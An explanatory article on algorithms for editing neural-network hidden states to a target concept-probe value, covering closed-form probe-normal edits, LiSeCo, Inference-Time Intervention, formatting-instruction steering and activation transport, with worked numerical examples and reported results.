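# Algorithms for Turning a Desired Concept Value into a Hidden-State Edit

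## Hidden states, concept probes and what an edit has to achieve

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms a vector of numbers and passes the result on. The vector at a given layer is the network's hidden state there (many papers say "activation" or "embedding"). Although nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, researchers can often use them to recover the value of a concept, a human-understandable property of the input such as whether a chest X-ray shows edema (a build-up of fluid) or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They do this with a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concept's value from the hidden state.

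Suppose a radiologist sees edema on a film, but the probe predicts none. She may want to know what the network would have diagnosed if its hidden state had carried the right value. One way to find out is to edit the hidden state until the probe predicts edema, then run the remaining layers from the edited state. Several algorithms compute such an edit. They differ in how far and in which direction they move the hidden state, but all rely on the assumption that the rest of the network uses the same numbers as the probe, which is often false.

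Cutting a network at one layer splits it into a lower part h, made up of the layers up to the cut, and an upper part g, made up of the layers after it. For an input x, the hidden state at the cut is z = h(x) and the prediction is g(z). An edit replaces z with another vector z′, so the output becomes g(z′). The edit doesn't change the trained weights of h and g, and it affects one input at a time.

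### Reading a concept with a probe

A linear probe multiplies each entry of z by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant to get the probe score, s = w·z + b. For a yes-or-no concept, the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95% and −3 means about 5%. For a numerical concept such as a year of birth, the score itself is the prediction.

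A hidden state with only two entries can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. X-rays with edema fall mostly in one region of the sheet and X-rays without it in another. A linear probe's decision boundary is a straight line between these regions, along which the score s = 0. The weight vector w, called the probe normal, is perpendicular to this line and points to the edema side. Moving in the direction of w raises the score fastest, and moving parallel to the line doesn't change it. With thousands of entries, the line becomes a flat hyperplane, but the same geometry applies. A nonlinear probe, typically a neural network with two or three layers, can have a curved boundary, in which case the direction that raises the score fastest varies from point to point.

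Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced such probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without influencing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate of their probes for the image's class fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers. Later layers cannot add information about the image, so the error falls because they rearrange the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

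Probing spread quickly after that, and between 2016 and 2019 it produced what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a rich catalogue of information present in hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe is trained after the network, in a separate run that doesn't use the network's output. A successful probe therefore shows that hidden states correlate with a concept, but not whether the network uses that concept. He reviews an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the model gained nothing by tracking it. Probes could still learn to predict the property from that model's hidden states. He also reports that nonlinear probes do well even on randomly assigned labels, which suggests that some of their accuracy comes from memorising.

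### Networks with a slot for the correction

Some networks let a person correct a concept directly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of a network to have one unit per concept, trained each unit to predict its concept, and computed the final output from those units alone. One of their models predicted ten clinical concepts from knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade the severity of arthritis. A user who disagrees with a prediction can overwrite it, and the upper layers then recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error of the grade, which ranges from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

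Overwriting a concept works here because the network predicts the grade from the concept units alone. The same paper describes a multitask network that predicts concepts on a side branch, so overwriting a concept does not affect the output. A probe on an ordinary network is also a side branch. Later layers do not receive its prediction, so changing it from "no edema" to "edema" does not affect the output either. The correction has to be made upstream, by changing z, and the problem is to find the right change. Koh and colleagues considered this an open problem. Even given a combination of neurons that predicts a concept well, they saw no clear way to edit the hidden state to change only that concept.

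Giving a concept its own slot in a model does not guarantee that correcting the slot's value will improve the prediction. "Concept Bottleneck Models" reports that when training gave concept accuracy too little weight, putting in the true concept values made the predicted knee grades slightly worse. In the paper's bird classifier, the final layer took in concept scores rather than probabilities, so no single score meant "yes, the wing is black". The paper used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for a present attribute and the 5th for an absent one, a choice it describes as ad hoc. Anyone who edits hidden states also has to decide how high a score should count as a yes.

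Bottleneck models also need expensive concept labels during training, and most networks already in use have no bottleneck layer. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions later methods that use a small labelled subset to convert one layer of a finished network into a bottleneck, but this produces a different network. Someone who wants to correct the original network, or to learn what it relies on, has to edit the hidden states it already has.

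### The nearest state with the right reading

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the task down as a constrained problem. Given the hidden state z, a probe q and the desired concept value c′, find the z′ that

minimises d(z, z′) subject to q(z′) = c′,

and then compute g(z′). Here d is a distance between hidden states, in their main experiments the ordinary Euclidean one. The constraint admits every state that gives the desired reading. For a linear probe and a chosen score those states form a hyperplane parallel to the decision boundary, and the minimisation picks the point on it closest to z.

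The edited hidden state should stay close to the original for two reasons. First, the hidden state carries everything else about the input that the upper layers need, and a larger edit is more likely to damage that information. Second, g was trained on hidden states from real inputs, so its output may mean very little for a state far from all of them.

The sigmoid approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite edit can bring a probe's output to exactly 1. For a yes-or-no concept, the desired value must therefore be a probability below 1, or equivalently a finite score.

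The algorithms fall into three families. The first, for linear probes, solves the problem in one step with a closed-form shift along the probe normal. The second, penalised gradient descent, also handles nonlinear probes. It drops the exact constraint and minimises a weighted sum of the probe's error and the distance moved. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) introduced the third, a search for counterfactual embeddings, meaning the states the network would have held if the concept had been different. The search starts at the original state and follows the gradient of the probe's error alone until the error stops falling.

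### Validity, proximity and taking hold

Laguna and colleagues judge an edited state z′ by its validity, meaning that the probe now predicts the desired value, and by its proximity, meaning that z′ is still near z. Both can be checked without running the upper part of the network, so a further test must check whether the final output changes in the way the corrected concept implies.

To apply that test, one must know what the concept implies. Tucker and colleagues give the example "I shot the elephant wearing my pajamas. Who wore the pajamas?" A probe for sentence structure might attach the pajamas to the elephant. If an edit attaches them to the speaker instead, a question-answering model should change its answer from "the elephant" to "I". In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) call a stricter version of the test "intervention faithfulness": the output after the edit should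 match what a known correct function gives for the new concept value. An output that changes in some other way, such as into gibberish, fails both versions.

A hidden state with two entries can show how an edit can be valid and close but have no effect on the network's output. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both tend to be positive when an X-ray shows edema and negative when it does not. The upper part of the network computes the probability of an abnormal finding from z₁ alone, as σ(3z₁). The probe uses only z₂, because z₂ follows the labels slightly more closely, and its score is s = 2z₂.

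For one patient who does have edema, the network produces z = (−1, −0.5). The probe score is −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of edema, and the network's output is a 5% probability of an abnormal finding. The radiologist asks for a probe score of +1. The nearest state with that score is (−1, 0.5), at a distance of 1 from the original. This edit raises the probe's probability of edema to 73%, but the network's output is still 5% because z₁ has not changed.

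If we replace the probe with one that weighs both entries equally, s = z₁ + z₂, this patient's score starts at −1.5, and the nearest state with a score of +1 is (0.25, 0.75). Moving to that state raises the output from 5% to 68%. This edit is longer than the useless one, about 1.77 against 1, so ranking the two from shortest to longest would have put the useless one first.

The difference comes from the angle between two directions. If the output depends on the hidden state z through a weighted sum u·z, a shift of length t along the probe normal w changes that sum by t(u·w)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The change is zero when u and w are perpendicular. Accuracy on unedited data does not reflect this, because z₁ and z₂ rise and fall together in that data and either one predicts edema, whereas the edit breaks the correlation between them.

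Hidden states in real networks have far more than two entries, and Tucker and colleagues ask how much the features of z that the probe uses overlap with those that the upper layers use to produce the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured that overlap in a language model answering true-or-false questions. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly they affected the gap between "True" and "False". Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped substantially more answers than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe or were chosen at random. An accurate probe can evidently put part of its weight on features that have little effect on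 the answer.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate hidden-state vector for each token at every layer. An edit therefore needs a site, which is a layer and a token position. For example, Emneby and colleagues edit the language model Llama-2-7B at layer 8, at the last token of a person's name, where the vector has 4,096 entries.

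*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these vectors change from layer to layer. Each layer reads a token's vector and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. This sum is called the residual stream. Anything added to it stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at layer 8 can still be present many layers later. Information passes between tokens only through attention heads, which read from one token's stream and write to another's.

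*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that in models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the next token is predicted from the final vector at the last token of the prompt. An edit at an earlier token can affect that prediction only if attention in a later layer carries it to the last token. Otherwise the edit has no effect, even if the probe used to make it tracks the right features.

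*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a probe can read a concept from hidden states that do not affect the model's answer. The study uses a vision transformer, where the tokens are patches of an image plus one summary token from which the answer is read. Huang and Chang trained the model to count black shapes, fitted linear probes for the count at each layer, and then copied the vectors of chosen tokens from one image into the run on another with a different count. In the final layers, probes on the tokens that cover a shape read the count with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens did not change the answer. Copying replaces the entire vector, so a smaller edit guided by the probe is unlikely to do more. Probes on the summary token also passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and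 Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to the summary token in the middle layers and has stopped using the shape tokens by the end.

They also found the reverse mismatch. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly from the shape tokens, yet copying just one of those tokens from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. These results come from one small model and synthetic images, with 20 image pairs in the copying experiments. Still, choosing the edit site by probe accuracy would have led to the final-layer shape tokens, where even replacing the whole vector had no effect.

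## Shifting straight to a chosen probe score: the closed-form edit

A linear probe gives a hidden state z the score s = w·z + b. The shortest edit δ to z that changes s to a chosen number t can be calculated in one line.

Adding δ to z changes the score by w·δ, so the edit must satisfy w·δ = t − s. Any δ splits into a part along the probe normal w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes the edit longer without changing the score, so the shortest edit has no such part and equals some multiple a of w. Substituting δ = aw gives a(w·w) = t − s, and therefore

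δ = (t − s) w / (w·w).

The length of this edit is |t − s|/‖w‖.

Take z = (1, 2), w = (3, 4) and b = −16. The score is 3 + 8 − 16 = −5, a probability under 1%. To reach t = 2, or 88%, the score has to rise by 7. Since w·w = 25, the edit is 7/25 of (3, 4), which is (0.84, 1.12), and its length is 7/5 = 1.4. The new state is (1.84, 3.12), and its score is 5.52 + 12.48 − 16 = 2. Changing only one entry would also work, but the edit would be longer, at 1.75 for the second entry or 2.33 for the first.

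The edit overwrites the hidden state's component along w and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. If one patient's score is −5 and another's is −1, both end up at exactly 2, and the difference between them along w is lost. Overwriting is harmless if w carries only the concept, but if the network also uses that direction for something else, such as the severity of a different condition, the edit erases that too.

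### Rescaling the probe

Doubling w and b doubles the probe's scores but leaves its decision boundary unchanged. In the example, w becomes (6, 8), b becomes −32 and the score becomes −10. If t is also doubled, to 4, the edit is 14/100 of (6, 8), which is again (0.84, 1.12). In general, multiplying w, b and t by the same positive number k multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the edit by k², so the edit stays the same.

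With t left at 2, however, the doubled probe gives a shorter edit, (0.72, 0.96), of length 1.2. The same target score can therefore produce edits of different lengths even for two probes that classify every input identically, because one is more confident than the other. That confidence depends partly on training settings such as the penalty on large weights. Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the decision boundary, which is comparable between probes on the same hidden states. The formula doesn't determine how far past the boundary t should lie, so this has to be found by experiment.

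### More than two concept values

A probe for the language of a text might choose among English, Spanish and Portuguese. It has a weight vector and a score for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The difference between two of these scores is itself a linear score, with the difference of the two weight vectors as its probe normal. To give class j a lead of m over class i, the edit is

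δ = (m − (sⱼ − sᵢ)) (wⱼ − wᵢ) / ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖².

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Because any wrong label will do, it computes the distance to the boundary with each other class, |sₖ − sᵢ|/‖wₖ − wᵢ‖, and crosses the nearest boundary.

Correcting a concept is harder because the target class is fixed, and beating the current class may not be enough. Suppose the weight vectors are (2, 0) for English, (0, 2) for Spanish and (1.5, 1.5) for Portuguese, with no constant terms, and the hidden state is (2, 0). The scores are 4, 0 and 3, so the probe predicts English. The shortest edit that brings Spanish level with English is (−1, 1), which has length 1.41. But at the new state, (1, 1), the scores are 2, 2 and 3, so the probe predicts Portuguese. The nearest state at which no class outscores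 Spanish is (0.2, 0.6), on the boundary between Spanish and Portuguese, and reaching it takes an edit of length 1.90. When the nearest such state lies on several boundaries, finding it requires solving a small quadratic program, which minimises squared distance subject to linear constraints.

### Curved boundaries

The formula also gives a method for nonlinear probes. Near any point, a smooth probe is approximately linear, and its gradient (the vector of its slopes with respect to each entry of z) plays the part of w. So one computes the closed-form edit for this linear approximation, moves there, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Each step is

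δ = (t − s(z)) ∇s(z) / ‖∇s(z)‖².

A probe with the score z₁² + z₂² − 9 has a circle of radius 3 as its decision boundary. At the starting state (2, 0), the score is −5 and the gradient is (4, 0). With t = 0, the first step therefore adds 1.25 to the first entry, which moves the state to (3.25, 0), slightly outside the circle. The second step moves it to about (3.01, 0) and the third to (3.00, 0), the nearest point on the boundary.

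Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stop as soon as the label changes, which here would be at 3.25. In their experiments, the steps often converged to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so they made the total change 2% longer. They identify the two-class procedure as a form of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated linear approximation. They also warn that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest change, since the nearest point on a curved boundary may not lie in the direction of the first gradient. On a small network for handwritten digits, its average change was still only 20% of the image's length, against 25% for an earlier method that solved a series of penalised optimisation problems and 100% for a single gradient step. It took 110 milliseconds per image, while the penalised method took over four seconds.

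The same algebra can fool classifiers, which should worry anyone who uses it to correct concepts. In one of the paper's examples, a change too small to notice makes the network label a photograph of a whale as a turtle, though a person still sees a whale. Similarly, editing a hidden state to satisfy a probe changes the probe's score, but the upper layers may respond as if the concept had not changed.

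### LiSeCo: editing only outside an allowed range

A model produces thousands of hidden states when generating text, most of which need no correction. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) introduced Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo) in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*. LiSeCo leaves a hidden state unchanged if its probe score is acceptable and otherwise moves it just to the edge of the acceptable region. They tested it on toxic language.

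They began with one problem that covered the whole network: choose an edit for every layer so that the sum of the squared lengths is as small as possible, while the probe at each layer gives a probability of toxicity of at most p. The edits depend on one another, because a change at layer 5 alters what layer 6 receives. Solving for all of them together would require backpropagation (computing gradients backwards through the network) during generation, which is slow, and the layers are so nonlinear that even then nothing would ensure the best solution. Cheng and colleagues therefore solved a separate problem at each layer:

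minimise ‖δ‖² subject to (probability of toxicity at z + δ) ≤ p.

Their probe has two weight vectors, one for non-toxic and one for toxic text, and no constant. Let w be the first minus the second, so that a higher score w·z means less toxic. The limit p then corresponds to a minimum score of ln(1/p − 1), and the solution is

δ = (ln(1/p − 1) − w·z) w / ‖w‖² if the probability of toxicity exceeds p, and δ = 0 otherwise.

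This is the closed-form edit with t = ln(1/p − 1). The minimum score is about 2.2 for p = 0.1 and about 4.6 for p = 0.01. If a hidden state has a score of 1, the probe assigns a 27% probability that it is toxic, and the edit would have to raise its score by 1.2 under the first limit and by 3.6 under the second. A state that already scores 5 is left unchanged under both.

The team trained a probe for every layer of the language models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They used 30,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and held out a fifth for validation. Each probe took the hidden state at the comment's last token as input. Averaged over layers, the probes classified between 86% and 90% of the validation comments correctly. The models then continued 300 prompts by up to 50 tokens each, with LiSeCo checking every layer. A separate classifier, trained on tweets, labeled the continuations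 as toxic or not, and the researchers rated how natural they sounded without knowing which method had produced them.

On prompts that had led to toxic text without any edit, lowering p reduced the share of toxic continuations in all three models. At p = 0.01, Llama did about as well as its instruction-tuned version. The text stayed fairly natural, whereas Activation Addition (ActAdd), which adds the same vector to every input, often produced strings of repeated syllables. The checks made generation between 8% and 17% slower.

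Cheng and Amo Alonso (2026) have since revised the paper under the title *LiSeCo: Linear Semantic Control for Language Generation*. The user now sets a lower and an upper limit for the concept's probability, and the edit moves the hidden state to whichever limit it has broken, so the method can strengthen a concept as well as suppress it. Gemma-2-2b replaces Pythia, and there are two new tasks, reducing negative sentiment and switching from English to Spanish. LiSeCo now edits every layer after layer 8, where the accuracy of the probes levels off. (Anyone implementing it should know that the appendix that proves the solution prints the sigmoid function in a place where its inverse belongs. For a limit of 1%, the printed formula aims at a score of 0.50, or 62%, instead of −4.6.)

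The revision also considers the reverse problem, which fixes the length of the edit and reduces toxicity as much as that length allows. The best edit is then a step of that length along the probe normal, the same for every hidden state. This is close to what ActAdd does. The standard version of LiSeCo adds a step size that adapts to each hidden state, moving it only as far as needed.

### What the guarantee covers

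The mathematics establishes only that the probe's reading at that layer is within the limits after the edit. This is narrower than the 2024 abstract's claim that the edit will "steer the output into the allowed region".

In the revision's experiments, the probes' readings fell within the limits for every model and task. This result is little more than a check on the code, because the same probes determined the edits. A probe with random weights would also pass, since the formula moves any probe's score to t. A closed-form edit always passes on validity and does as well as possible on proximity, so the only open question is whether it changes the model's behavior.

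Cheng and Amo Alonso prove a condition under which the guarantee would extend to the text. Suppose a(g(z)) is the toxicity score of the text that the upper layers g produce from hidden state z. If the probe's score q(z) equals a(g(z)) for every possible z, then controlling the probe's score also controls the text's toxicity score. Agreement on the training data is not enough, because an edit may create a state that no real input produces. The upper layers are highly nonlinear, so a linear probe is very unlikely to match a(g(z)) everywhere, and Cheng and Amo Alonso say that these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

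The 2024 results show how poorly probe scores can match the toxicity of the generated text. If the guarantee had carried over to the text, the share of toxic continuations would have stayed below p for every model, but it did so only for Mistral. Cheng and colleagues suspected the probes were at fault, so they compared the probes' scores with those of the external classifier. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the texts in the same order, was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and an indistinguishable-from-zero 0.06 for Pythia. Yet Pythia's probes had the highest validation accuracy of the three. They classified other people's comments well but were nearly useless for predicting whether the external classifier would label the model's own text toxic.

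In the revision, tightening the limits still moved the output steadily in the intended direction, but the measured values did not match the limits. Even the most extreme settings did not eliminate toxic or negative text. Switching the output to Spanish worked far better. An external classifier gave an average probability of Spanish of 0.91 for Gemma and 0.99 for the other two models, but this depended on editing many layers. When LiSeCo edited only the last layer, the average was between 0.40 and 0.45 in all three models, although the probe at that layer would have classified the output as Spanish every time.

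Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the probes for the Spanish task on one kind of text and tested them on three others. The table gives the average probability that the continuation was in Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
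| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese instead, probably because the probe was trained only to distinguish English from Spanish. Such a probe can classify any Romance language as "not English", so an edit can reach the target score without producing Spanish. Gemma also tended to write several more tokens in English before it switched. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that LiSeCo is better at preventing an unwanted property than at removing one already in the prompt.

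### Later tests and variants

The most direct follow-up, *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), used a probe with one class per language. It compared LiSeCo with ActAdd and with difference-in-means steering, which subtracts the average hidden state for source-language texts from the average for target-language texts and adds a multiple of the result to every state. The models had to continue short stories in another language without being instructed to.

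A continuation counted as a success only if a classifier identified it as the target language, its content was closer to the story's correct ending than to a wrong one, and its wording was about as predictable as the model's normal output in that language. The predictability test used simple word-sequence statistics instead of a neural language model, because neural models give repetitive text good scores. The same problem appeared in the original 2024 LiSeCo paper, where naturalness ratings did not correlate with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The 2026 revision of LiSeCo still relies on perplexity to judge text quality, so its claims about naturalness deserve some caution.

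For most of the eight models, LiSeCo did at least as well as difference-in-means and needed much less tuning, though results varied considerably between models and language pairs. These results are better evidence than the probe readings because they concern the text itself, but they are not independent, since Amo Alonso is an author of both papers.

Michaelov and colleagues also give a reason to expect the shortest edit to preserve meaning. They cite a hypothesis that a sentence's hidden state is closer to that of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences in the other language. If so, the nearest point in the Spanish region should have the same content. The argument depends on the probe's region matching the one the model uses, and the nearest point on a flat boundary need not resemble the hidden state of any real Spanish sentence.

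*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) applies the same rule to models that describe images. A linear score tracks whether the description is still grounded in the picture, and when the score drops below a threshold, the method makes the shortest edit that will bring it back up. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) keeps a closed-form solution but replaces Euclidean length with a measure that accounts for the hidden states' covariance.

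*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probe with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around an average, that models the hidden states of desirable answers. The ellipsoid bounds the target region in every direction, whereas a linear probe allows everything on one side of a flat boundary, including states far from any the network has ever produced. But the ellipsoid is harder to estimate. Jiang, So and colleagues had fewer than ten example answers per question for vectors of 4,096 entries, so they had to pool the ellipsoid's shape across questions and simplify it. They also trained a function to move hidden states towards the ellipsoid, instead of using a one-line formula. On a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, the resulting edits made models more truthful than several earlier methods did.

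## How far past the boundary to move: truthfulness, formatting and toxicity edits

The closed-form edit does not specify the target score t. Researchers have chosen t in several ways, and a poor choice can spoil an edit even if its direction is right.

We can compare their rules along a single axis. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of the edit, and let p be a hidden state's position along u, measured from the decision boundary. (For a linear probe, p is the score divided by ‖w‖.) Moving the state from p to p′ means adding (p′ − p)u to it. Suppose that training examples without the concept lie between −4 and 0, with an average of −2, and that examples with the concept lie between 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The table shows where each rule moves states that start at −4, −1, 1 and 3 when we want the concept to be present. The probe already classifies the states at 1 and 3 as having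 the concept.

| Rule | New position p′ | From −4 | From −1 | From 1 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the boundary | 0 if p < 0, otherwise p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Go a fixed margin m past it (m = 1) | m if p < m, otherwise p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Move every state by the same amount a (a = 4) | p + a | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Move to the average of examples with the concept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
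| Move to the 95th percentile of all training examples | about 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Stopping at the boundary leaves the probe undecided, so it is rarely enough. In LiSeCo, the probability limit sets the margin.

Moving every state by the same amount is the only rule here that overshoots. The shift of 4, which is the distance between the two averages, moves the state at −4 only to the boundary but sends the two correct states to 5 and 7, beyond every training example. The average and percentile rules can't overshoot in this way, but they disturb correct states. The average rule, for example, moves the state at 3 back to 2, weakening a concept that was already right. Checking the probe first and editing only the states it puts on the wrong side of the boundary avoids both problems, although a fixed shift would still leave the two wrong states three units apart.

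The fixed shift remains popular because a vector that is the same for every input can be built into the network's weights as a constant, after which the edit adds no computation at run time.

The percentile rule, which Koh and colleagues used for their bird classifier, keeps the new score within the range of the final layer's training inputs. But the percentiles are taken over all training images, so if fewer than 5% of them show some attribute, the 95th percentile may be the score of a bird that lacks it. Corrections helped this classifier less than one whose final layer was trained on true yes-or-no values, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was partly to blame. They trained another version whose final layer takes probabilities, so that a correction is a 0 or a 1. Corrections then worked better, but the classifier's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

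### A fixed number of standard deviations: Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied a fixed shift to make language models more truthful. Later papers routinely use their method, ITI, as a baseline. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, probes told true answers from false ones 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers, and ITI is meant to close that gap.

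It edits the outputs of attention heads before the model adds them to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token of a question and its answer. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these they took a direction θ of length 1 pointing towards true answers, and measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. At every token the model generates, ITI adds

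ασθ

to the head's output. Multiplying by σ puts all heads on a common scale, so one number, α, sets the strength for all of them.

Li and colleagues had no theory of what the strength α should be, so they tried a range of values. They scored each one by multiplying the share of answers that were true by the share that were informative. As α grew, this score rose and then fell, and they settled on 48 heads and α = 15.

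If a head's outputs for true and false answers formed two bell curves of equal width, a probe accuracy of 83% would put their averages less than two standard deviations apart. ITI's shift of fifteen standard deviations therefore moves the outputs far beyond those typical of true answers. The text may stay coherent because ITI shifts only 48 of more than a thousand heads. When Li and colleagues shifted all of them, the best α fell to 5 and the results were worse.

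The direction of the edit mattered more than its length. Li and colleagues tuned α separately for each of several directions in LLaMA-7B, which scored 30.5% without an edit. A shift of 20 standard deviations in a random direction raised the score only to 31.2%. The normal of an accurate probe again had only a weak effect, raising the score to 34.8% with α = 15. The direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones gave 42.3% with α = 20, and they used it in their other experiments.

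The edits made answers more truthful, but with stronger shifts the models more often answered "I have no comment", which counts as true but is uninformative. In Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues let the user choose the balance, with a higher α if false answers are the main worry and a lower one if helpfulness matters too. Two fine-tuned language models graded the answers. In a blind check, human graders found that these models slightly overrated truthfulness and slightly underrated informativeness.

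With the same directions and strength, the shift also improved LLaMA-7B's scores by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points on three question sets that were not used to tune it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *IDEEA* that the hidden states for a concept form several clusters, so a single direction corrects some inputs too much and others too little. Their method clusters each head's outputs for true and for false answers, then pairs the clusters so that the lines joining them are as nearly parallel as possible. At each token, it moves the head's output along the line that best fits the output's current position. On TruthfulQA, its combined score was on average 9.9% higher than that of the best fixed-direction method. They still set the strength, α, by trial and error, to 2, 4 or 6.

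### Aiming at an average: formatting instructions

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used the average rule to make models obey formatting instructions, such as answering in JSON, in lowercase or in German. They ran the same requests with and without an instruction and subtracted the hidden states at the last token. The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, gave the direction u. For a new hidden state z, the edit is cu, with

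c = p̄ − u·z,

where p̄ is the average of u·z over the prompts that contain the instruction. This is the closed-form edit with u in place of the probe normal and p̄ as the target. If a state already lies past the average, c is negative and the edit pulls it back. Stolfo and colleagues made the edit at one layer and at every token, so each token received its own c.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. When the prompt didn't mention the instruction, the unedited models complied by accident about 10% of the time, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. The edit raised compliance to about 30%. Since the formula puts every edited state exactly at p̄, the 70% of cases that still failed cannot be explained by edited states falling short of the target. Some of these failures come from instructions that got no edit because no layer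 had helped on validation examples. Other instructions are hard to capture with an average. One asks the model to finish with a particular sentence that varies from prompt to prompt, and an average over many such sentences probably doesn't encode any one of them.

When the prompt contained the instruction, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time without the edit, and the edit notably improved compliance in two of the four models. Stolfo and colleagues checked the quality of each answer by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about it. The edit lowered quality slightly, about as much as writing the instruction into the prompt did. In a few cases, the edited models repeated themselves or produced nonsense.

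To make a model use a particular word, they started from the value of c given by the average rule and searched nearby values on held-out examples. To forbid a word, they subtracted the direction for including it. This worked, whereas the direction computed from prompts such as "ensure the word does not appear" made the word more likely, presumably because those prompts mention it.

Length has no single correct target, so they computed a direction from requests for brief answers and set the edit strength c by hand. In one example, Phi-3 wrote a 324-word movie plot without the edit, and 228, 203, 81 and 23 words with c at 5, 10, 20 and 40. The 23-word version was still a sensible one-sentence summary. Concepts that come in degrees may allow a wide range of useful strengths, at least along a direction the model responds to. When prompts set a limit of one to five sentences, an edit with c =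 20 made the model comply more often at each limit.

### Mapping one distribution onto another

The average rule moves every state to the same point along u, but the states of real examples with a concept are spread out. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce both the average and the spread. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), is based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible.

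For numbers on a single axis, the cheapest way is to preserve their order. The value at the 10th percentile of the examples without the concept goes to the 10th percentile of those with it, and so on up the scale. AcT approximates this map with a straight line. It sorts n values a without the concept and n values b with it, pairs the smallest with the smallest and the largest with the largest, and fits

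T(a) = ωa + β

by least squares. If mₐ and m_b are the two averages and a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values, then

ω = Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − mₐ)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b) / Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − mₐ)² and β = m_b − ωmₐ.

Take three examples without the concept, at −4, −2 and 0, and three with it, at 1, 2 and 3. The slope is ω = 4/8 = 0.5, and β = 2 − 0.5 × (−2) = 3. The map sends −4 to 1, −2 to 2 and 0 to 3, which reproduces the target values exactly. A fixed shift of 4 would give 0, 2 and 4, too low at one end and too high at the other. (Anyone coding this should use the formula in the conference version, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025). The 2024 preprint divides by the spread of b instead of a, which would make the slope here 2.)

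The exact map from one normal distribution to another is a straight line whose slope is the ratio of their standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal, the slope is 1 and the map is a fixed shift. In Gemma2-2B, toxic and non-toxic sentences gave different spreads, which is the reason to fit a slope instead of using a fixed shift.

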